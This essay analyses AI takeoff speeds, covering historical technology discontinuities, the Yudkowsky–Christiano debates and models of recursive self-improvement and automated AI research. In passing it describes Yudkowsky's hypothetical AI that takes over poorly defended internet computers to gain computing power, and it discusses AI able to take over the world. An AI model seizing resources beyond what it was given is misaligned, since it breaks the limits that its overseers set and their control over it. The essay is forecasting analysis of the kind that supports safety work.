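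The two sides also interpret Go differently. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. The commenter who raised the efficiency point estimates that this second stage took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects slower gains when AI in general matches top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the 5.5 standard deviations he assumed for Go would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power. But a team that had started with one gaming card could get even that increase from a very large data centre. Slower gains would therefore delay takeoff mainly if the first working version already needed a huge cluster, and Byrnes and his critic disagree about whether it would.

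Researchers may already have the core. Another commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". As further evidence, the commenter notes that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, as though they had all reached the same limit. If the core is already known, most of the remaining work may be adding hardware, which AI Impacts would ordinarily expect to bring continuous progress. Byrnes answers that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and none has produced a simulation of much practical use.

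Evolution gives a reason to doubt that the core is all or nothing. Natural selection proceeds by small steps, and each step usually has to help the animal. One commenter inferred that the brain must consist of many innovations that were useful on their own, so a partial copy should be useful too. Another pointed out that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, from cruder machines that worked. But someone who copied a modern engine part by part might have nothing that ran until the last part was in place. Researchers who learn from the brain may put its parts together in a different order from evolution, so neither a gradual nor an abrupt evolutionary history would guarantee the same pattern of progress in AI.

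Byrnes answers that an unfinished brain-like AI might work to some extent, but nobody would care until it was nearly complete, because language models would do everything better. This becomes more plausible as language models improve, but they also become more likely to transform the economy first. World output could then double over four years, as Christiano predicts, before a different kind of AI brought the hard takeoff that Byrnes expects.

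## Technological history and competition as grounds for the default

Human evolution is a single case, but the history of technology offers many, some with centuries of records. A forecaster can count how often progress jumped in those cases and use that frequency as a starting point for AI. Christiano also expects few jumps in AI because competing developers seldom leave a large gain unclaimed for long. Either argument would give a default of smoothness some support that doesn't come from ignorance.

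### Counting jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept adding to until 2020, is an attempt at such a count. The reviewers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered these by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on some specific measure. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, this might be the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, or the cost of cleaning it.

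For each new data point, the reviewers estimated the earlier rate of progress and how long the same gain would have taken at that rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and stands at 800 now. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. It calls one robust if a reviewer judged that it clearly broke an established trend, because a record that lies above a few scattered points isn't very surprising.

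Of the 38 trends in the finished study, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was large and robust. Only ten events produced all the large, robust discontinuities. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

Nuclear weapons are among the most extreme discontinuities in technological progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares the power of explosives with that of the same weight of TNT. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful. That jump equals about eleven doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the earlier pace of two doublings per thousand years. AI Impacts puts the discontinuity at about 7,000 years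 of earlier progress.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, advanced the speed record for the crossing by about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for some eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had also gained speed gradually. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, and Grace estimates that if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But planes took another sixteen years to reach the necessary range of about 1,600 miles, so all the speed they had gained by then showed up in the transatlantic record at once.

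Many other trends were smooth. The reviewers found no ten-year discontinuity in the performance of particle accelerators, in deaths from syphilis after penicillin was introduced, or in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. They also found none in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main competition in 2012, though they had only two earlier years to compare it with.

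A forecaster can draw two very different frequencies from these results. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or about 3% over thirty years, but such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The yearly figure suits forecasting whether a jump will happen next year. Someone asking whether AI will jump from human level to far beyond it should probably start nearer to 14%, because that question is about one particular stretch of progress, whenever it comes.

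Neither number makes jumps look impossible, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few, but the reviewers later came across many discontinuities where they weren't particularly looking for them. This weakens Christiano's argument from the lack of good historical examples, since people may be bad at thinking of them.

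### What the counts leave out

The reviewers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so the frequencies they found are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts describes them as a loose upper bound. However, some other choices in the study's design could hide jumps or make them look smaller.

How far ahead of trend a technology appears depends on which curve a reviewer fits to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a definite date, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Christiano expects AI progress to be hyperbolic too, so the same choice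 would arise there. The choice matters even more for explosives, where a straight line through the figures for conventional explosives would put nuclear weapons about three million years ahead.

The method also requires at least two earlier data points. AI Impacts' record of aircraft speeds begins in 1903, so the Wright brothers' first flight can't count as a discontinuity. The record's only discontinuity of more than ten years came in 1956, when a British jet was 19 years ahead of the trend. An invention that does something entirely new isn't counted unless it also beats an older technology on some shared measure, as planes did once they could compete with ocean liners. Yudkowsky's favourite examples are mostly inventions of this kind, so the count is little evidence of how often they occur.

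Good records are another requirement. Around fifty of the suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, and the reviewers dropped many because they found no data. It is hard to know which way this biases the result. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but the reviewers suspect they lack records of earlier gins.

Measuring jumps in years can also mislead about how much the world would change. A measure that grows by 1% a year rises 2.7-fold in a century, while one that doubles every year rises about a thousandfold in a decade. AI Impacts would call a sudden 2.7-fold gain in the first measure large and a sudden thousandfold gain in the second moderate. A moderate discontinuity in AI could therefore be far more dangerous than most of the large ones in the study.

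A smoothness prior usually disfavours sharp changes in the rate of progress as well as jumps. Grace found fairly sharp changes in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic broke the record for the highest temperature at which a known material could conduct electricity without resistance. The jump equalled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace thinks a jump may be a warning of more fast progress to come, although she calls this a quick observation that somebody should check.

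### Industries and prototypes

These frequencies are useful only if AI resembles the technologies they come from. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case, and the choice of class can determine the answer. Christiano compares AI to heavily funded industries, such as semiconductors, in which many firms make small improvements. Yudkowsky compares it to first prototypes, such as the atomic pile and the Wright Flyer.

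In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky complains that the essay finds a reason to exclude every abrupt case while treating competitive manufacturing as "totally in the right reference class". The complaint is fair for any class chosen after seeing which cases were smooth. But people remember the atomic pile and the Wright Flyer because they were abrupt and important, so a class made of such cases is also selected by outcome. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this when he said that the history he knew might be "a selective focus of history on the more interesting cases".

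A fairer class of prototypes would include the disappointing ones. The *Great Eastern* was a very bold prototype, but its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. Its new owners used it to lay telegraph cable. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. A fairer class of industries would likewise include any that a newcomer overturned with a different method.

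One way to choose between the classes is to find out what makes progress smooth and check whether AI has that property. Christiano says progress is smooth when people are directly trying to improve the thing being measured. AI Impacts drew a related distinction when sorting its trends, separating features, which are desirable but aren't the main purpose of a technology, from performance, which roughly is.

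| Kind of measure | Example | Trends | Discontinuities of 10+ years | Number per trend | Large ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | Size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | Intensity of a light source | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | Cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | Real price of books | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

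Measures of performance had far fewer discontinuities than product features, as Christiano would expect. Nuclear weapons also fit his view, since they were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives but not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. However, there are only six performance trends, and the 73 discontinuities in product features include some double counting, such as the Pyramid of Djoser, which counts separately in several records of tall structures. Grace still lists it as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort into improving them directly.

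Hanson's view is that innovation is mostly an accumulation of small gains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this view with gears, which led to steam engines, which led to railways. It suggests another test, because if Hanson is right, no single discovery can put anyone far ahead. Suppose a technology doubles in performance every year through seventy separate improvements of 1%. If only one firm finds one of them, it gains a lead of about five days. If the whole doubling comes from one idea, the lead is a year.

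A forecaster could therefore look at the sizes of past improvements in AI. But a long list of small improvements wouldn't rule out a large one, because the chance of a large one depends on how quickly improvements become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a field has had a hundred improvements of at least 1%. If improvements ten times as large are a tenth as common, the field should also have had about ten of at least 10% and one of at least 100%. If they are only a thousandth as common, it would probably have had none of at least 10%. For this reason, Grace suggests studying the distribution of improvement sizes, which seems a better way to choose between the classes than arguing whether AI is more like a microchip or an aeroplane.

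The same technology can also belong to different classes at different times. In 2021 the two men discussed Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had just released. Yudkowsky thought it had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it, but still almost useless, and expected it to improve gradually from there. He cared most about whether the first version of a technology arrives before or after the point at which the technology would be a very big deal. If it arrives before, the impact will be gradual even if the prototype appears suddenly.

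### Why someone sells the worse version first

Christiano's causal argument is an attempt to show that first versions do arrive early. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the idea that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than to do it well. With the premises about money and competition that he adds elsewhere, the argument is roughly this:

1. A slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so it becomes possible earlier.
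2. The worse version would already be very valuable.
3. Developers can recognise its value and raise the money for it.
4. So somebody builds and sells it as soon as it is worth the cost.
5. If many well-funded developers do this at every stage, nobody is likely to find a large gain that all the others have missed.
6. So the usefulness of the best available AI rises in small steps.

The argument describes a process, and it also implies where the process should fail, which is wherever one of the premises is false.

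The first premise is more plausible than it may sound, because developers can choose in what ways an early version is worse. Christiano applies this to universality, the ability to learn almost anything given enough time. If universality is very useful, he expects designers to give up speed or low cost to get it as early as possible. The first universal AI would then be slow, expensive, and weaker than a human in many ways. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but pointed out that the argument doesn't show how long people would have before somebody gave the system a hundred times as much computing power.

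Christiano argues that an AI able to take over the world would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed, because investors would have funded the weaker AI first. He reasons that if someone can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising $5 billion for one that could only transform it, because the investors would have had six months of enormous profits.

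Yudkowsky replied that half the money might not buy anything close to half the result. Evolution produced *Homo erectus*, "which is a slightly worse human", before it produced humans, but *Homo erectus* didn't have a slightly worse industrial economy. He also thought that developers with a powerful but unfinished system might keep it quiet to avoid unwelcome attention. He accepted that earlier versions might make some money. For instance, a company might sell superhuman translation for six months without coming close to doubling world output.

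The argument therefore depends heavily on the second premise, which is a claim about AI in particular. A cotton gin that works 95% as fast as a better one is worth nearly as much, but a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river is worth nothing, and competition does not make a technology more like the gin.

Christiano said it would count against his view if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost. A tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it went well. By this standard, a $100 million project that creates a $1 billion product is unremarkable, but one that creates a $1 trillion product should be extremely rare. Bitcoin's design cost very little, and Yudkowsky put the value it had reached at around a trillion dollars, which seems to count against Christiano. But reaching that value took more than a decade, during which buyers and miners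 put in a great deal of their own money.

### Fields with secrets

The day after their conversation, Yudkowsky wrote another reply, mostly attacking premises 3 and 5. He drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", things that people could find out but that few yet know. Thiel thinks people must believe in secrets to be motivated to innovate. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture of AI contains none. In his view, it requires that no group could spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. That would require many powerful organisations to know which approach will work and how profitable it will be, and to have already acted on that knowledge.

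Yudkowsky compared this to an imaginary world that had factories for mRNA vaccines ready before Covid-19, because investors had worked out that fast vaccines would be very profitable in a pandemic. The real world had no such factories. This is a good example of a large, foreseeable gain that nobody claimed, but it may not tell us much about AI. Governments in the imaginary world did not cap vaccine prices, so part of the difference is that real investors expected smaller profits. AI developers have had more freedom to set prices, and Yudkowsky described programming tools like Codex as relatively unregulated.

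His point about where people invest is stronger. People can spend enormous sums on a field and still leave parts of it unexplored. Besides the Wright brothers, he gave the example of the first atomic pile, which was a very small part of all military research. Suppose a hundred companies are working on AI, 91 of them on the same popular approach and one on each of nine others. The field as a whole is very competitive, but a company with an unpopular approach has no close rival that might sell a worse version first. Byrnes expects this situation.

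However, having no rivals isn't enough to produce a sudden jump, because a lone company still has to start with early versions that may be worse than what everyone else already sells. Christiano accepted that a newcomer with a faster rate of progress could bring a giant gain. The size of the gain would depend on whether people began to use the new approach when it was slightly worse than the old one or only once it was far better, and he bet that they would begin when it was slightly worse. He also doubted that an approach could be good at general problem solving without helping with what people were already doing with machine learning. If he is right, developers using other methods would notice the new approach and adopt it early.

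Yudkowsky didn't claim that every field has important secrets, and he could imagine AGI arriving through many small innovations, each costing perhaps $10 million, with all the main developers heading in the right direction. Even then, he added, one developer might be well ahead, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was in an industry where competitors invest billions. Christiano agreed that someone could still pull ahead when companies were investing hundreds of billions, though he thought it would be hard. Yudkowsky wanted to know how Christiano could be confident, in 2021, that the path to AGI would be so well known.

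### AlphaGo and the arrival of a large laboratory

Christiano replied, in part, that jumps happen where people have spent little. He said he would expect this, because it is easier to improve something that nobody has invested much in. He separately predicted that developers would spend so much on AI that the supply of skilled workers would become the main limit. At the time, he put spending on the relevant technologies at perhaps $1 billion a year, and it has since grown enormously.

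The test case in the conversation was AlphaGo, whose jump Christiano put at "more like a few years" of progress. He thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where a single programmer could previously produce the best system. Zen, an earlier Go program, was mostly one person's work. He concluded that a few serious competitors would be enough to prevent a similar jump in another field, without trillions of dollars of investment.

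Suppose a program gains the same amount of strength every time the total effort behind it doubles, and one programmer has worked on it for sixteen years. The next doubling would take that programmer another sixteen years, but a team of sixteen could do it in one. Progress would be regular relative to effort, but the progress expected over sixteen years would arrive in one. If the field already had 2,560 person-years of work behind it, the same team would add less than 1% to the total in a year, and hardly anyone would notice.

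Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes an AI Impacts list of research projects that described Go as a particularly important case to check, with an adjustment for better hardware. But the finished study doesn't include Go among its 21 areas, and the only AI areas it covers are chess and image recognition. A jump of a few years is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity on the study's scale. Christiano's separate, higher estimate for the 2017 version of the Go program would only just reach that threshold.

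Christiano said that he didn't know in much detail what had happened with board games, and that he shouldn't get too much credit for fitting a theory to past events. Yudkowsky also saw that Christiano's explanation could protect the theory from any counterexample, because after any jump somebody could define the field narrowly enough to say it had been empty. When AlphaGo appeared, other companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's hardware was trying to build a system just like it, so the field was nearly empty if defined as Go rather than software.

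The explanation is useful only if forecasters decide beforehand what counts as a crowded field. A reasonable rule would be to count the groups that are attempting the same task, by any method, with enough money to match the leader. By that rule, computer Go was clearly uncrowded before AlphaGo, and general-purpose AI development is now very crowded. This supports Christiano's default for the systems that companies are racing to improve. The support is weaker if the decisive advance comes from a method those companies have dismissed, because their spending then does little to produce earlier versions of it.

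### Smooth benchmarks and the people who make them

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only after someone tells its developers about batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train by keeping their internal values within a steady range. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects. But he thought the best system in the world rarely improves so suddenly, because leading developers have already made the easy improvements.

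The history of batch normalisation partly supports his argument, but for a reason that complicates it. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* examines results on ImageNet, a photo-labelling test. The paper that introduced the technique reduced the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Yet Greenblatt considers it a large advance, because removing it from current systems would greatly harm their performance even if developers adjusted everything else to compensate. He explains the small improvement by saying that the researchers wanted to beat the record and stopped tuning their system once they had. Later researchers then achieved more of the technique's potential gain through a series of small improvements on the record.

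If this is common, a smooth benchmark curve can conceal large discoveries. Suppose a new method could cut errors from 5% to 3%, but each team publishes as soon as it beats the record by 0.1 points. The curve will fall in twenty even steps, although a single idea made all of them possible. A developer with a strong incentive, such as a large commercial or military prize, might go straight to 3%. Greenblatt therefore warns against assuming that progress will stay as smooth when much more money is at stake and researchers have different incentives. As an exception, he notes that residual networks, which let information skip some layers, do seem to have beaten the record by a lot.

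A commenter on the essay saw little difference between these incentives and the ones that will produce AGI. He expected large numbers of people to work hard for even tiny improvements in a fairly mature technology. This is Christiano's premise 5, and it gives a reason for the smoothness to continue. But companies that compete for customers don't stop after narrowly beating a record, unless stopping is cheaper or they prefer to save further improvements for their next product. Christiano himself said that the steps in usefulness would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something.

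The same commenter thought the disagreement was about how mature AI is. The first plane to fly more than a few kilometres was a discontinuous advance, while airliners now improve only modestly from year to year. If developers can reach AGI by enlarging the networks they already have, the abrupt early discoveries are in the past, and further progress should resemble that of airliners. If AGI needs a few new ideas, those ideas will come at the start of a new curve, however smooth the old one has been. He added that even a well-funded field might still have some simple and powerful discoveries left to make. Researchers seem to explore most such fields efficiently, but he thought relativity might be an exception in physics.

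## Feedback and the claim that a gradual takeoff would need a coincidence

Competition may explain why human developers improve AI in small steps. But if AI systems do the research themselves, each improvement also speeds up the search for the next, and such feedback can cause abrupt change even when every law behind the process is smooth.

The nuclear pile is a simple case. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. With a factor of 0.999, a reaction shrinks to about 0.00005 of its original strength after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The strength after 10,000 generations is a smooth function of the factor, but someone who slowly adds uranium to the pile will see little change for a long time and then a great deal of it.

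In a pile, the factor stays roughly the same as the reaction grows. AI research might speed up or slow down as ability rises, so forecasters use a more general equation:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is ability, dx/dt is how fast it is rising, and c sets the pace at the start. The feedback exponent, p, is how strongly ability speeds up further gains. If p is 0, ability has no effect on the pace and rises in a straight line. If p is 1, ability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if p is below 1, each takes more.

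The next table starts from x = 1 and sets c to 1.

| Time | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | no finite value |

At time 2, an observer would need fairly accurate measurements to tell these curves apart. By time 10, the last one has gone to infinity. No real system can do that, so the equation must stop applying at some point, but ability could rise enormously before then. A smoothness prior can't be used to choose between the curves, because all three are smooth until the last one goes to infinity.

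### The keyhole argument of 2008

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used this kind of mathematics to argue that AI would either fizzle or explode. He compared a bond whose owner spends the interest with one whose owner reinvests it. The first brings in the same amount every year, while the second grows exponentially. Human researchers have been adding to a growing stock of knowledge, but their brains have stayed the same. An AI that rewrote itself would also be improving its own ability to make improvements.

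Yudkowsky thought that recursive self-improvement should peter out quickly if improvements didn't bring enough further improvements, and otherwise run away. A gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Growth was exponential while people did the research, and he thought it would be very odd if it stayed exponential once the improving computers did the research instead.

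Yudkowsky declined to calculate the curve. Real development would include insights, bottlenecks and sudden gains in computing power, and he expected feedback to magnify every irregularity. Phil Goetz, a commenter, thought this undermined the argument. He wrote that if nobody can predict the course, Yudkowsky should say he doesn't know what will happen. In Goetz's view, Yudkowsky wasn't entitled to claim that only a narrow range of conditions would produce a gradual takeoff, or that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Another commenter pointed out that compound growth can have any rate, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't try to estimate it.

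Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis, which astronomers at the time still gave a small chance of hitting the Earth. Someone unsure of its exact path could still be confident that it would miss, because it would have to pass through a small keyhole in space to hit the Earth. Similarly, he thought that most possible speeds of self-improvement were far too slow or far too fast for human beings, just as most of the universe is far too cold or too hot to live in.

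Yudkowsky's logic is right, but the asteroid calculation needs two numbers, the width of the keyhole and the width of the strip where the asteroid might cross. If the keyhole is 600 metres wide and, as far as astronomers know, the asteroid is equally likely to cross anywhere in a strip 600 kilometres wide, its chance of passing through the keyhole is one in a thousand. If they narrow the strip to one kilometre and the keyhole is still inside it, the chance is 60%. Astronomers get both widths from measurements and the law of gravity, but Yudkowsky had no comparable measurements of p.

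His argument therefore does contain a default drawn from ignorance, because it assumes that p could lie almost anywhere and that nothing pulls it towards 1. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over values from 0 to 2 gives p a 5% chance of being within 0.05 of 1, but that chance rises to 50% if they spread their belief evenly from 0.9 to 1.1.

Even so, almost any view that spreads probability over a range of values for p gives very little to p being exactly 1. If self-improvement were the only thing driving progress, permanent exponential growth would be a coincidence. But a gradual takeoff doesn't require permanent exponential growth, so the argument fails. At p = 0.9, growth slows only gradually. In the table, ability on that path has grown a thousandfold by time 10, while its percentage growth rate has only halved.

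### Ways around the keyhole

Progress can also stay exponential with p well below 1 if some outside input keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1995 model by Charles Jones in which steady technological growth depends on ever more research effort. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to an input that doubles every year. If p is 0, ability eventually doubles every year too. If p is 0.5, it quadruples, and if p is 0.8, it grows 32-fold. Every value of p from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives steady exponential growth, so Moore's law did not require p to be exactly 1.

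Computing power is an input of this kind in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI systems replaced human researchers tomorrow and the chip supply kept growing at that rate, progress could stay exponential for a wide range of exponents below 1. Yudkowsky's warning would apply if feedback were strong enough without the extra chips, or if AI also sped up the growth of the chip supply.

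The exponent p can also change along the way. AI may be much better at some parts of research than others, and Cunningham and colleagues think this unevenness is very likely to cause growth spurts. Suppose 90% of the cost of training a system goes on operations that AI can make cheaper and 10% on operations that it can't. Even if AI cuts the first cost to nothing, training becomes only ten times cheaper. Feedback might be explosive at the beginning of this process and very weak by the end. If p changes continuously from above 1 to below 1, it has to pass through 1, and growth is roughly exponential for a while around that point. This doesn't require a coincidence, though growth might be extremely fast by then.

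People might deliberately keep AI progress near the point where growth stays exponential. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, agree that sustained exponential growth seems very unlikely if it depends on an exact value, but they point to Covid as a counterexample. Forecasters expected each infected person to infect on average either more than one other, so that the disease would sweep through the population, or fewer than one, so that it would die out. In many countries the number stayed near one for long periods because governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell.

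Goetz had raised a similar possibility in 2008, saying that Yudkowsky's intuition worked only if the process had no negative feedback. Yudkowsky accepted that bureaucracy slows human economies when times are good, but he blamed human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI wouldn't remove the obstacle. People outside an AI company can slow it down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. But governments could respond to Covid because they could count infections and had weeks to act. Governments may have neither advantage if the feedback happens inside a company's computers and each doubling takes a few days.

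### How long one unit of time lasts

A nuclear chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 1.001 doubles after about 693 generations. That takes a little over a minute if a generation lasts a tenth of a second, and almost two years if it lasts a day. In a reactor, a small fraction of the neutrons come out seconds late, which makes the average generation long enough for operators to control the reaction.

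The growth equation has a similar gap, because p doesn't determine how long one unit of time is. With c set to 1, a unit is the time ability would take to double if it kept growing at its initial pace. Growing from 1 to 1,000 then takes about 61 units if p is 0.5, 6.9 if it is 1, 1.9 if it is 1.5 and 1.0 if it is 2.

| Length of one unit | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 | Values of p for which growth takes 1 to 20 years |
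|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61 years | 6.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year | 0.73 to just under 2 |
| 1 month | 5.1 years | 6.9 months | 1.9 months | 1.0 month | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| 1 day | 61 days | 6.9 days | 1.9 days | 1.0 day | −0.33 to 0.17 |

None of the ranges in the last column is narrow, and only the first includes p = 1. If a unit lasts a year, even strong feedback takes a year or two to bring a thousandfold gain, whereas if it lasts a day, feedback that fades quite quickly still brings the same gain in two months. The total time can be misleading when p is high. With p = 2 and a unit of a year, for example, the first doubling takes six months, but the last hundredfold gain takes only about five weeks.

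So the dispute is at least as much about the length of the unit as about p. Goetz pointed out that AI starts on a human timescale, because people do all the work of improving it until it becomes very capable. Christiano similarly argues that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Suppose human researchers working alone would double AI's ability in a year. When AI systems first contribute as much as the researchers do, the next doubling takes about six months, assuming the two contributions simply add up. The unit at the start of takeoff is therefore likely to be months long. This argument is based on how AI would replace people, so it doesn't depend on treating smoothness as the default.

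Progress inside AI companies so far fits this fairly well. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code from 2021 to 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. The latest stage has gone quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human oversight, up from 1% in March. If people still had to do the other 74% at their old speed, research would be only about 35% faster even if AI did its share instantly.

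By the same arithmetic, the later stages could go much faster. If every task is necessary and AI does its share instantly, research is twice as fast when people do half the work, ten times as fast when they do a tenth, and a hundred times as fast when they do a hundredth. A steady fall in the human share therefore speeds up research most near the end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: it makes AI researchers cheaper to run, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect may matter more, because cheaper AI researchers help little while the rest of the work is waiting on people.

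By the end, the AI workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, though they allow for anything from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the estimated 10 trillion or so tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI systems used on tasks lasting up to eight hours in one set of research tests. They assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it does, and the last missing skill arrives suddenly, the pace could rise a great deal very quickly.

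In 2008, Yudkowsky described a different sudden change. He imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, so it takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made the AI only ten times as fast, the fifty years would become five. In the growth equation, this multiplies c by ten and cuts every duration in the table to a tenth, without changing p. Whether an AI could gain that much computing power depends on how much its developers have already given it, and the large AI companies now use a great deal.

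### Measuring the exponent

Forecasters no longer have to rely on a prior for p, because several groups have tried to estimate it from data. Eth and Davidson use a related quantity, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. They consider a scenario in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Better software would then mean proportionally more research each day, and progress would accelerate if r were above 1.

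In their simplified model, p equals 2 − 1/r. The next table converts the central estimates of r they report, all from the research group Epoch AI, into values of p.

| Field | r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.75 | 119% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 1.09 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 1.29 | 82% |
| Learning from trial and error | 1.6 | 1.38 | 77% |
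| Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle) | 3.5 | 1.71 | 61% |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field, but its range of likely values for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which puts p between 0.75 and 1.58. The evidence leans towards acceleration without ruling out the opposite. Epoch also had to estimate research effort by counting people who published papers. It measured the computing power needed to train systems, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the cost of running them.

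Efficiency data leave out new abilities and improvements that developers make after training. Eth and Davidson think that each could double r, and their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. The adjustments are plausible but rough, and both raise r. Without data, the estimated chance of acceleration would depend on the choice between r and p. Treating all values of r from 0.5 to 4 as equally likely gives acceleration an 86% chance, while treating the corresponding values of p, from 0 to 1.75, as equally likely gives it 43%.

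A value of r below 1 wouldn't guarantee a gradual takeoff either. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r is 0.9 and the first doubling takes three days. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but there are still about 30 in the first year, which multiplies ability about a billionfold. They equate this to about five years of progress at the pace of early 2025, so people would probably remember that first year as an explosion, even though the pace drops steeply in later years.

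Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. Their growth equation uses separate values for the returns to adding researchers, 1.40 on average, and for how quickly ideas become harder to find, 1.01. The exponent is one plus the difference, or 1.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what is now a year of progress takes about five weeks.

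The equation would make ability infinite less than two months later, so it can't hold for long after that point. While it holds, the takeoff is hard to classify because it gives about a year and a half of increasingly obvious warning, then leaves institutions very little time to respond. The takeoff also begins only after AI has fully automated the research, and the equation ignores any shortage of computing power or data.

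The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that feedback would be so strong. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that growth runs into bottlenecks, and that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in what computers can do. The estimates of r already allow for ideas becoming harder to find, since that makes each doubling of software quality require more research, but they don't address his point about computing power. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality is worth doubling the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable when the improvement makes a system more capable instead of cheaper. With their averages, progress accelerates only if each doubling of quality multiplies the effective number of researchers by at least 1.65. They assume a factor of 2, but nobody knows whether the real factor is as high as 1.65.

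### Researchers without enough computers

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other work that never directly became part of a product. A company with a million AI researchers could still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

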